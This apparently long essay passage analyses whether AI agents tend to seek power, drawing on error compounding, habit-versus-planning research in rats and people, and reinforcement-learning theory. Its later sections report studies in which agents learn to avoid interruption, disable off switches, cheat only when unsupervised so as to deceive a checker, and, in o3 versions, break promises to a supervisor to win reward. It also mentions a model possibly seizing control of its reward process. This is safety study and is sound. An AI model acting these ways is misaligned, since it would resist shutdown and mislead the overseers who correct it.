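The formula behind the second figure is common in work on AI agents. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it as a simplified model in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If every step succeeds independently with probability p and no error can be repaired, the chance of completing a task falls to s at a length of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. That chance drops below one half at the 7th step when p is 0.9, at the 69th when p is 0.99, and at the 693rd when p is 0.999. An even chance of completing 50 steps requires a p of about 0.986, so a modest improvement in reliability can make a long plan feasible.

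In their experiments, the steps were not independent. The researchers gave language models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in, a task that requires no planning. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem. The best of them at the time, GPT-5, could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

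Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a task would take a person. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on, which would make long plans more likely to succeed than a constant rate implies.

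Zhao argues that the usual data cannot support this conclusion. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task but varies between tasks. The long tasks it completes will mostly be ones with a low rate, so its overall failure rate will seem to decline with length. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao's analysis of such runs gives some evidence that the rate rises within tasks for five leading models in one dataset, but in a later dataset the result depends on how researchers obtained the human completion times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes the likely alternative as a split between runs that go well and runs that derail badly.

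### Retrying and error correction

The second robot's chance of 0.005 also assumes that it gets only one attempt. If a lapse just sends it back to the start, it has an even chance of succeeding within 135 attempts. Most attempts end early, so it needs about 1,930 steps on average to complete an unbroken run of 50. A robot that keeps trying could take that many steps if nobody is monitoring it.

The robot does far better if it can resume its plan after a lapse than if it has to restart. If the only change to the original example is that an unplanned step wastes one move instead of undoing all earlier progress, the robot needs about 56 moves on average at the same 90% planning rate. With a limit of 60 moves, it succeeds 97% of the time.

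To resume, an agent must usually notice that something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60% if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

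In practice, agents have often recovered poorly from errors. Wang and colleagues used a language model to examine 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These proportions come only from failed runs, so they exaggerate how seldom agents recover in general, but they show that having the relevant information is not enough for recovery.

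An outside program can also correct errors without relying on the agent to notice them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a puzzle into single moves and asked a small language model for each move several times. The program accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If the right answer has probability p on each try and competes with a single wrong one, the program accepts the right answer with probability

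1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For the robot that plans 90% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes raises the reliability of each step to 98.8% and the chance of completing all 50 steps to 54%. A lead of three raises the chance of completing the plan to 93% and takes fewer than four tries per step on average. Meyerson and colleagues' system used a lead of three and made over a million moves without an error. Somewhat unreliable parts can therefore carry out a very long plan together. However, the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, which an agent pursuing its own plan would have to provide itself.

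Voting works only if the errors are not strongly correlated and the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. It reinforces whatever an agent does most of the time, and the robot at the switch usually rolls by. If that robot decided each pass by voting until one option led by three, its chance of flipping the switch would drop from 10% to about 0.14% per pass, and its chance of flipping it at least once in 50 passes would drop from 99.5% to 6.6%. The error correction that makes the frequent planner's long plan feasible would therefore suppress most of the rare planner's opportunism.

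## Habits and planning in animals and people

The formula for an agent that mixes goal-based choice with a fixed response used a constant probability p that the agent chooses by its goal. Experiments on animals and people suggest that p varies with practice, time pressure and how much there is to gain. An agent that mostly acts from habit might therefore still plan on the few occasions when it could gain or lose a lot of power. If so, how often it plans overall would be a poor guide to what it does on those occasions.

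### The devaluation test

Two old theories can explain why a hungry rat presses a lever for food, and only one of them involves a goal. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that animals learn which outcome an action produces, while Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response (Drummond and Niv, 2024). If the rat stops wanting the food, Tolman's theory predicts that it will press less, while Thorndike's predicts that it will carry on as before.

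Adams and Dickinson developed the devaluation test to find out. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, they make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea.
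3. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses, but deliver no food.

The lever must deliver no food during the test. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn from experience that pressing now had a bad result, and even a habit would fade. Without pellets, to press less for this food than for one it still wants, the rat must combine two things it already knows: the lever produces these pellets, and it no longer wants them.

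Rats with moderate training press a lever less once the food it delivers has been devalued, while rats with extensive training keep pressing. The same action therefore starts out goal-directed and becomes a habit with practice.

Extensive training does not always make behaviour insensitive to devaluation. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) review the exceptions in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. If a rat can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, both actions stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. So does the last action before eating, when the rat reaches into the food tray, although the evidence for this is weaker. Overtrained rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, also still respond to devaluation, whereas moderately trained rats with damage to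 part of the prefrontal cortex do not. Habitual and goal-directed control can evidently each produce the behaviour without the other.

An overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever after the food has been devalued, but this is not the kind of persistence that contributes to instrumental convergence, which is looking for another route to a goal when one is blocked. The devaluation test does not show whether the rat would look for another route to food if the lever jammed.

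### Measuring planning in people

Many human studies use the two-step task. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) presents it as a space game in which the player first picks one of two spaceships. The red ship might fly to the green planet 70% of the time and to the purple planet 30% of the time, while the blue ship does the reverse. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens, which may give the player treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

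Suppose the red ship makes its rarer trip, to the purple planet, and the player finds treasure there. A model-free player becomes more likely to pick the red ship again, because reward followed that choice. A planner becomes more likely to pick the blue ship, which usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. People's choices typically show a mixture of the two patterns, so researchers estimate a weight w for each player:

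value of a ship = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

A pure planner has a w of 1, and a purely model-free player has a w of 0.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) combined a version of this game with a devaluation test. Ninety people played online for gold coins in some rounds and silver coins in others, and each choice cost one cent. After 200 rounds, the researchers told players that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would earn nothing. The players then had ten more rounds with each colour, without seeing the results. The sensible response was to stop playing for the colour whose container was full and save the cent.

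Players who planned more during the game did this better. For each additional standard deviation of planning, the difference between the two colours was about 1.3 rounds larger, out of a possible ten. The strength of model-free learning had no detectable effect. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 95 people chose between an action that usually led to gold and one that usually led to silver.

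The result leaves unclear what a habit is. Someone who keeps working for a worthless coin may have a strong habit or just be planning poorly. Gillan and colleagues acknowledge that the devaluation test cannot separate these explanations. Only planning predicted the result, which points towards poor planning.

People's results on the two-step task and the devaluation test are also only loosely related. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, gave separate versions of both to 18 men and found that those who planned more were more sensitive to devaluation. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, found only a weak correlation among 28 people, and no link between model-free learning and habit.

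### The trouble with finding human habits

If people form habits as rats do, longer training should make them less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 2009 in an experiment with 31 people, and for years theirs was the only such demonstration. De Wit and colleagues then reported five failed attempts to produce the effect.

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
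|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected one wrist |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Pressing keys for sweets or corn chips | 64 | One day or three | People ate their fill of one snack |
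| Pressing keys for sweets or popcorn | 51 | One day or three | People ate their fill of one snack |

Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, responding fell by an average of 74% for the disconnected wrist and 2% for the other. People who worked for sweets and corn chips for three days pressed the keys about 8,600 times on average, compared with 1,900 for those who worked for one day, but they adjusted to devaluation just as well as the one-day group.

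Two later replications of the snack experiment, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of training. But most participants in both training groups kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten their fill of. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, which would make their behaviour goal-directed.

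To test this, they replaced snacks with money. The 107 students pressed keys for diamonds and gold bars, both of which raised their pay, until they learned from a message that one would now reduce it. About two thirds of the students adjusted strongly, and many of the others adjusted to some extent. The share who adjusted strongly was 56% after one day of training and 77% after three, whereas habit formation would have made it fall with more training.

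In this experiment and both replications, people whose ratings showed weaker devaluation also changed their behaviour less. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so weak devaluation may explain only part of the apparent habit. Still, an observer who dismisses a behaviour as mere habit may be underestimating how much the agent wants the outcome.

Habits do appear when people have to respond quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned a response to each of four signals, then new responses to two of them. People with four days of practice made the old response more often than people with one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare. Practice had apparently created a habit that people could override with goal-directed control if they had slightly more time.

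### How the brain may choose between habit and planning

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain has a planner and a model-free controller, and relies on whichever has the more certain estimate of an action's value. In their model, the planner searches a tree of consequences. For example, pressing a lever releases a pellet, which the animal can then take from the tray and eat. Each step of the search adds some computational error to the planner's estimate. The model-free controller looks up a stored value, which involves almost no computation but takes a lot of experience to become accurate. The model measures the uncertainty of each estimate by the variance of that controller's probability distribution over the action's true value.

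In simulations, this rule reproduced the main findings from rats. Early in training, the planner's estimates were more certain because each new experience could be used to revise all of them at once. With practice, the stored value of pressing the lever became more certain than the planner's estimate, and pressing became a habit. Reaching into the tray took one less step of search, so the planner's estimate remained more certain for that action. The planner's estimates also remained more certain when there were two actions and two foods, because the rat had less experience with each. Daw and colleagues predicted that unexpected changes in a task would favour planning too, since they make relevant experience scarcer.

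This account does not include effort, which seems to matter. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to hold numbers in mind during some rounds of the two-step task, and in those rounds the signs of planning almost vanished. They suggest that people plan when the extra reward is worth the cost. In simplified form, planning is worthwhile if

stakes × (reward from planning − reward from habit) > cost of planning

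The two accounts make different predictions if every reward becomes five times as large. A rule based on uncertainty gives no reason to expect more planning, because larger rewards don't make either controller's estimates more reliable. The cost-benefit rule predicts more planning, but only in tasks where planning already brings more reward than habit.

The original two-step task is not one of them, as Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, showed. One reason is that the ships are so unreliable. Suppose the best alien on the purple planet pays out 60% of the time and the best on the green planet 30%. The chances of treasure are then

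blue ship: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

red ship: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39

The chance of a reward differs by 30 percentage points between the planets but by only 12 between the ships, so choosing the right ship makes less difference than choosing the right planet would. The researchers designed a new version in which each ship always reaches the same planet and the aliens give varying numbers of points. Players start each round with one of two pairs of ships, and both pairs fly to the same two planets. A planner can apply what it learned with one pair to the other, while a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. Planning correlated with earnings at 0.55 in the new version, compared with 0.10 in the old one.

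Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then ran both versions with some rounds worth five times as much as others, and told players the stakes at the start of each round. People planned more in high-stakes rounds of the new version, but not of the original. The cost-benefit rule predicts this, because planning gained players almost nothing in the original version, even when the stakes were five times higher. The difference between versions also counts against the idea that a big prize simply makes people think harder.

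Other work supports the cost-benefit account. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* again found more planning at high stakes. In *When models matter* (2026), people who had often switched between the two starting points, which is when planning is most useful, planned more in a later test than people who had mostly repeated the same one. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes how the two accounts can fit together if uncertainty and mental effort both enter a single cost-benefit calculation.

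### Habit when power is at stake

If planning increases with the stakes, habit weakens convergence pressure less in important decisions than in routine ones. Suppose an agent chooses by its goal in 20% of routine decisions and 90% of important ones, and otherwise follows a fixed response that leads to shutdown. If one decision in a hundred is important, it chooses by its goal about 21% of the time overall. With two alternatives to shutdown, the earlier formula for average survival, 2p/3, gives 14% at the overall rate and 60% at the rate for important decisions. The majority tendency to survive disappears at a rate of one half, which is well above the overall rate but well below the rate for important decisions. An observer who measured only the agent's everyday behaviour would therefore badly underestimate the pressure in important decisions. This error would not arise if the agent planned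 at random, whatever the stakes.

The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that people plan more in a small game when an experimenter announces a bigger prize, but chances to gain power often come unannounced. A clerk who habitually walks past an unlocked records room every day has to notice the opportunity before its value can affect what the clerk does. Kool and colleagues raise the related problem that calculating exactly how much planning would help takes a lot of planning itself. They suggest that the brain instead learns from experience how well each controller does in a given task. A unique opportunity to gain power has no such track record, so an agent might plan less than the opportunity warrants.

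The evidence that people plan more in new situations is weaker than the evidence about stakes. The rat experiments and the prediction by Daw and colleagues suggest that people should plan more in new situations. However, *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* found less planning when the links between first choices and their results kept changing. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* found that people planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on model-free control when complexity and uncertainty were both high. Planning needs a usable model of the situation, so people may plan more when they have a new goal in a familiar building, but may not in a strange building whose doors keep moving.

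Important moments can also bring hurry and distraction, which favour habit. People automatically tend to act faster when they expect a reward and to hold back when they expect punishment, even if the opposite would be better. In an experiment with 55 people, Algermissen and den Ouden found that higher stakes made people slower but no better at overcoming this bias (*High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*).

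*Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection* reports studies that come closer to self-preservation. In two-step games set in a fictional forest, people planned more to gain protection than to gain rewards or avoid punishment. Safety is useful for most goals, so the finding fits the idea that planning is strongest where convergent goals are involved, although the participants faced no real danger.

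The argument also depends on there being two distinct controllers and a mechanism that chooses between them, and researchers dispute both. *Hierarchical Action Control* states that it is unknown whether such a mechanism exists, and that it can be hard to tell what people learn in multi-stage games. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training on the two-step task did little to shift people towards either kind of control, although practice is supposed to favour habit. Some researchers doubt that there is a model-free system at all. In response, Weilun Ding's doctoral thesis reports both model-free and model-based learning signals in the striatum, from brain scans of people playing the two-step task.

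On another view, a habit is a sequence of actions that runs as a unit once triggered, as when a driver decides to go home and then changes gear without thinking. Such habits can serve a plan. They would affect how smoothly an agent seeks power, but would not reduce its reason to seek it.

Even if there are two controllers, they may pursue the same ends. Daw and colleagues treat them this way, with habit as the method that takes less computation, so an agent could keep up a rewarding way of gaining power without planning it afresh each time. Habits can also prompt planning. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic reports before leaving work and then uses them to plan the best route home. Similarly, a clerk who tried every door out of habit would find the unlocked records room and could then start to plan.

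## What learning without planning does to power-seeking

A system that doesn't plan can still learn to seek power. A model-free learner comes to value whatever has regularly led to reward, and tools, money, access and protection often lead to it. But the learner cannot recognise power in a form it never encountered in training. Whether it learns to resist interruption depends on the learning rule, and under some common rules it has no reason to.

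### How a stored value forms

Suppose a robot takes a key from a hook, carries it to a locked cupboard and opens the cupboard, which earns a reward of 1. The robot stores a value V for each of these situations, and every value starts at 0. After each step, it adjusts the value of the situation s that it has just left, using the temporal-difference update:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

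Here r is the reward for s, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate. When γ is 0.9, the value of the open cupboard approaches 1. The value of standing at the cupboard with the key approaches 0.9, and the value of holding the key at the hook, two steps before the reward, approaches 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The table shows how the values grow when α is 0.1.

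| Trials | Key in hand at the hook | At the cupboard with the key | Cupboard open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On the first trial only the open cupboard gains value, because the other two lead to situations that are still worth 0. Value then spreads backwards, one step per trial at first. The robot ends up valuing the key highly, although it has stored nothing that represents the fact that keys open cupboards.

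Now suppose someone empties the cupboard and the reward stops. Each visit lowers the value of the open cupboard by a tenth, so it halves in about seven trials. The key keeps its value longer because the values of the later situations have to fall first. The value of standing at the cupboard takes 17 trials to halve, and the value of holding the key takes 27. A planner that learned the cupboard was empty would immediately leave the key on its hook. Researchers use devaluation experiments to detect this difference.

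### Which kinds of power it learns to value

Training on varied tasks can bring an agent's stored values close to POWER, a formal measure of how well an agent could do on average across many goals. Suppose the three drinks in the office kitchen carry new random rewards between 0 and 1 each day, and the office robot sees these rewards only when it enters. If the robot learns to take the best drink, the value it stores for entering approaches 3/4 before discounting, which is the kitchen's POWER, compared with 1/2 for the dock. The robot will come to prefer the kitchen because more options are available there, though it never compares the number of options.

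A learned attraction to power can also persist after the power stops being useful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which a neural network moved through mazes, picking up keys and using them to open chests. It earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

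Every maze was different, so the network had to reach the keys by routes it had never practised. If training includes plenty of blocked paths, a learned attraction can therefore lead a system to find another route when one is blocked, which the robot that just pushes at a locked door cannot do.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case involving self-protection. An agent gathers apples and can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster and is destroyed with it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. In both games, the lack of planning made the agent seek power more than the task justified, since an agent that planned for chests or apples would have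 stopped collecting keys or shields once they were no use.

Training often cannot prevent an agent from valuing keys for their own sake, because when keys are scarce, this produces nearly the same behaviour as valuing them as a means to open chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives an example with a proxy goal that rewards keys as well as chests. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with this goal collects keys a little too early but still opens chests. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys, and the difference becomes obvious.

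A robot that learns without planning may not recognize new forms of power. If someone leaves a master key card on a desk and the robot has never encountered one, its table of values contains nothing about cards. A planner that knew what cards do would take it. A neural network can extend its responses to unfamiliar objects, but it does so based on their resemblance to familiar ones. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A network trained on brass keys might likewise reach for a brass doorknob and ignore the card.

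### Learning from interruption

Freedom from interference is one of the classic convergent goals, and a learner can acquire it from experience alone. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its owners wanted it to go out.

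Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should temporarily replace the robot's own choice of action, so that it does not look like an event in the world. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard model-free algorithms, both store a value for each action in each situation. After every action, they move its value towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest stored value of any action in s′)

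Sarsa: r + γ × (the stored value of the action actually taken in s′)

An example from their proof shows why the difference matters. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.5 can stay put and earn 0.9 per step, or move and earn 1 per step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 in total and moving is worth 2. But people force the agent to stop for a step on at least half its visits to the new place, and it earns nothing on those steps.

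The stops don't change Q-learning's target for moving on, which remains 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the best action in the second place is still worth 2. Sarsa's target uses the action that actually followed. A forced stop is worth at most 1 (nothing now, then at most 2, discounted by half), so after an interruption the target for moving on is at most 1.5. If people interrupt half the visits, the average is at most 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, without representing people or off switches. "Safe Sarsa" removes this effect with a small change: its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one that people imposed.

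The proofs describe what happens in the long run if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. They also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which excludes permanent shutdown. A learner can be indifferent only to interruptions that replace its actions. If the interruption is instead an event in the warehouse robot's environment, like weather that ends its trip, Q-learning will learn to avoid the trip too.

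Q-learning's indifference to interruption does not come from its lack of planning. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of the same property for an idealised planner that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Like Q-learning, this planner eventually acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

### When someone else changes the action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to anything that makes an agent's executed action differ from its chosen one, including supervision, faulty motors and self-inflicted damage. It compares Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the agent's chosen next action in its target, as Safe Sarsa does, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the executed one. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and favours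 those that get the most reward, without storing a value for any situation.

In one of their environments, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and gets the other one 10% of the time. It can do either task honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating earns 1 more in each. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor forces it to abort, for a reward of −3.

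The table gives the learned behaviour in this environment and in two others. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might stop it from reaching its goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions become random.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | Cheats in simulation | Cheats in reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
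| Q-learning | Real | Yes | Tries to | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Yes | Tries to | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Yes | Tries to | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Real | No | Yes | 2.7 | Yes | No |

Q-learning keeps trying to cheat in the real task even though the supervisor keeps catching it. It assigns the loss of 3 to the forced abort, so the stored value of cheating stays at 3. Empirical Sarsa assigns the loss to entering the real task and learns to go where there is no supervisor. The evolution strategy does best by behaving honestly in the simulation and cheating in the real task. A person who did this would be deceiving the supervisor, but the algorithm only keeps policies that earn more. It needs far more training than the others to find this policy.

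Q-learning is safe to interrupt because it ignores forced stops when it learns, and for the same reason it doesn't protect itself from changes to its own behavior. The whisky makes an agent's later actions random, and both algorithms that leave the off switch alone drink it because they ignore those random actions as they would forced stops. The tendencies to avoid interference and to preserve oneself therefore weaken together here, unless the designer specifies which changes the algorithm should treat as part of the world.

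Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly towards actions that preceded reward. It behaved differently from all the other algorithms, and they left a precise account of its behavior to later work. Developers train language models with more elaborate algorithms related to REINFORCE, so we can't assume that those models share Q-learning's indifference.

### Goals that fit the training

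So far the learner has faced situations like those in its training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what a trained agent would do in a new situation where it could shut down. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented by a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

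For example, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Its behavior in training was consistent with either trying to reach the coin or trying to reach the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar apply the swapping argument to goals in this set. Suppose one compatible goal gives shutdown a reward of 30 and an unfamiliar workshop a reward of 2 per visit, and the agent could stay in the workshop indefinitely. With γ at 0.9, staying has a total discounted reward of 20, ten times the reward for one visit, so the agent prefers to shut down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying gives 300 and shutdown gives 2, so the agent prefers to stay. The agent never encountered either state in training, so the new goal fits its training behaviour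 just as well.

The workshop is what the paper calls a recurrent state, one that the agent can keep returning to. If n recurrent states can each trade rewards with shutdown in this way, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals that are not indifferent to shutdown favour avoiding it. A state qualifies if its discounted visits add up to more than one. For a state that the agent reaches every tenth step, the total is about 0.6 when γ is 0.9 and 9.6 when γ is 0.99, so more states qualify for patient agents.

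The result also assumes that the agent has finitely many states and actions and that no reward is negative. If shutdown had a reward of −0.5 and the workshop −1, shutting down would be better both before and after the swap, because the agent incurs the workshop's penalty repeatedly. The new situation must also be cut off from every state the agent visited in training, but most unfamiliar situations contain much that is familiar.

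The most doubtful assumption about the goal is that training picks it at random from the compatible set. Langosco and colleagues got the same kind of misdirected behaviour from repeated training runs, which suggests that training favours some compatible goals over others. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels also made the network much more likely to pursue the coin. So even if a high share of compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, that is weak evidence that any particular agent's goal does.

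### If training produces habits instead

Krakovna and Kramar's proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, which they list among the assumptions that need further study. If the agent instead learns only a table of habits, the table has no entry for a new situation, so swapping two rewards there doesn't change the agent's behavior.

Suppose such an agent picks at random when it has no stored response, and one of its four available actions shuts it down. It avoids shutdown three times in four, which looks like the majority tendency. But its chance of surviving ten such situations in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, whereas an agent whose goal favoured staying on would survive all ten. If the new situation resembles an old one, the agent may repeat its old habit, and the outcome then depends on whether that habit happens to keep it running.

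A version of the counting argument still holds, but it applies to the training process, as with the chess machine that plays from a book. Turner illustrates it with a Q-learning agent that can go up for candy, right for chocolate or down for a hug. Only one outcome is rewarded, and the agent has 100 steps to explore. It will very probably learn to take the rewarded action. If it never finds that action, it is equally likely to settle on either of the others. Averaged over the three possible reward locations, it settles on each outcome a third of the time, so it is twice as likely to learn to go for candy or chocolate as for the hug.

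A planner would show the same two-to-one tendency, although the trained agent only repeats a stored response. The symmetry fails if some outcomes are much harder to find by trial and error. Turner's result also concerns all the rewards a developer might have chosen, so it gives no reason to expect a habit of fetching hugs to turn into a habit of fetching candy after training.

Model-free training can also produce a planner. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one wrong push. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by model-free methods. They could predict from its internal activity which way it would later push the boxes. They also saw it drop unworkable routes and form new ones, and changing its internal plan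 changed its moves to match. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of a learned model of the game's movements in a similar network, along with a mechanism for backing out of dead ends.

"Model-free" therefore describes how a system learned, which doesn't determine how it now chooses. Krakovna and Kramar's first assumption is more plausible for a network like this than for a table of values. Still, the researchers found plans about moves and boxes on a small grid, and a network that can make those plans may not be able to plan around an off switch.

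### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Even when a trained system has a goal, that goal need not be reward. Turner argues that in methods such as REINFORCE, reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it still has no trained tendency to press it. It might even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish where it is.

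Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward, such as clean floors. The CoinRun experiments support this, because reward shaped both the network's stored values and its choice of actions without becoming the goal of either. The coin was the only source of reward, but the stored values were highest at the end of the level and barely changed when the coin was missing. The part of the network that chose actions did not follow those values closely. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through every time, past the point with the highest stored value.

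This claim is about what reward does by default, but some systems do come to track reward. Turner has since acknowledged that a language model may already be able to think about reward when reinforcement learning begins, because it has read so much text, and that training could then strengthen such thoughts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found evidence of this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others described the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

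A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment resembles a devaluation test, in which a pure habit would have stayed the same. By the late stage of training, the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward, so reinforcement learning had produced more than a set of fixed responses.

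A system that tracks the grader may have a reason to gain influence over it, but the rubbish robot has no such reason unless its training happened to reward gaining that influence. Højmark and colleagues mention, as an extreme possibility, that a model might try to seize control of the reward process. Their experiments measured honesty and coding style and did not test for this.

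## Exploration and spontaneous behaviour

"Exploration" can mean acting at random, travelling to a random destination or seeking out novelty, and each affects the pressure to gain power differently. An agent that acts at random rarely gains anything that takes several correct moves in a row, but one that picks a random destination and then travels there usually does, because it needs such things to reach most destinations. A drive for novelty or variety can lead an agent to protect itself and keep its options open even when it has no other goal, although it can also draw the agent into danger.

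### Random actions and random destinations

Turner and Tadepalli compare acting at random to turning a car's steering wheel at random, which is different from driving to a random place. Turning the wheel at random will probably cause a crash within a few streets, while driving to almost any address requires keeping the car on the road and buying fuel.

The difference can be very large. Suppose the office robot starts in a room that contains 10 of the building's 1,000 possible destinations. The only way out takes ten correct moves in a row, and the robot has four moves to choose from at each step. If it picks a destination at random and can get there, it leaves the room 99% of the time. If it picks each move at random and a wrong one sends it back to the start, it needs about 1.4 million moves on average to get out. If a wrong move destroys the robot instead, it gets out about once in a million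 attempts.

The way out is a bottleneck because the routes to many different places pass through it. Convergent goals are often similar. Staying alive or getting a key is useful because many plans depend on it. But random moves seldom lead through a bottleneck, even when most plans require passing through it. Random actions can still produce an advantage that takes a single step, such as flipping the switch that disables the caretaker's remote control.

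### Finding the way out of the first room

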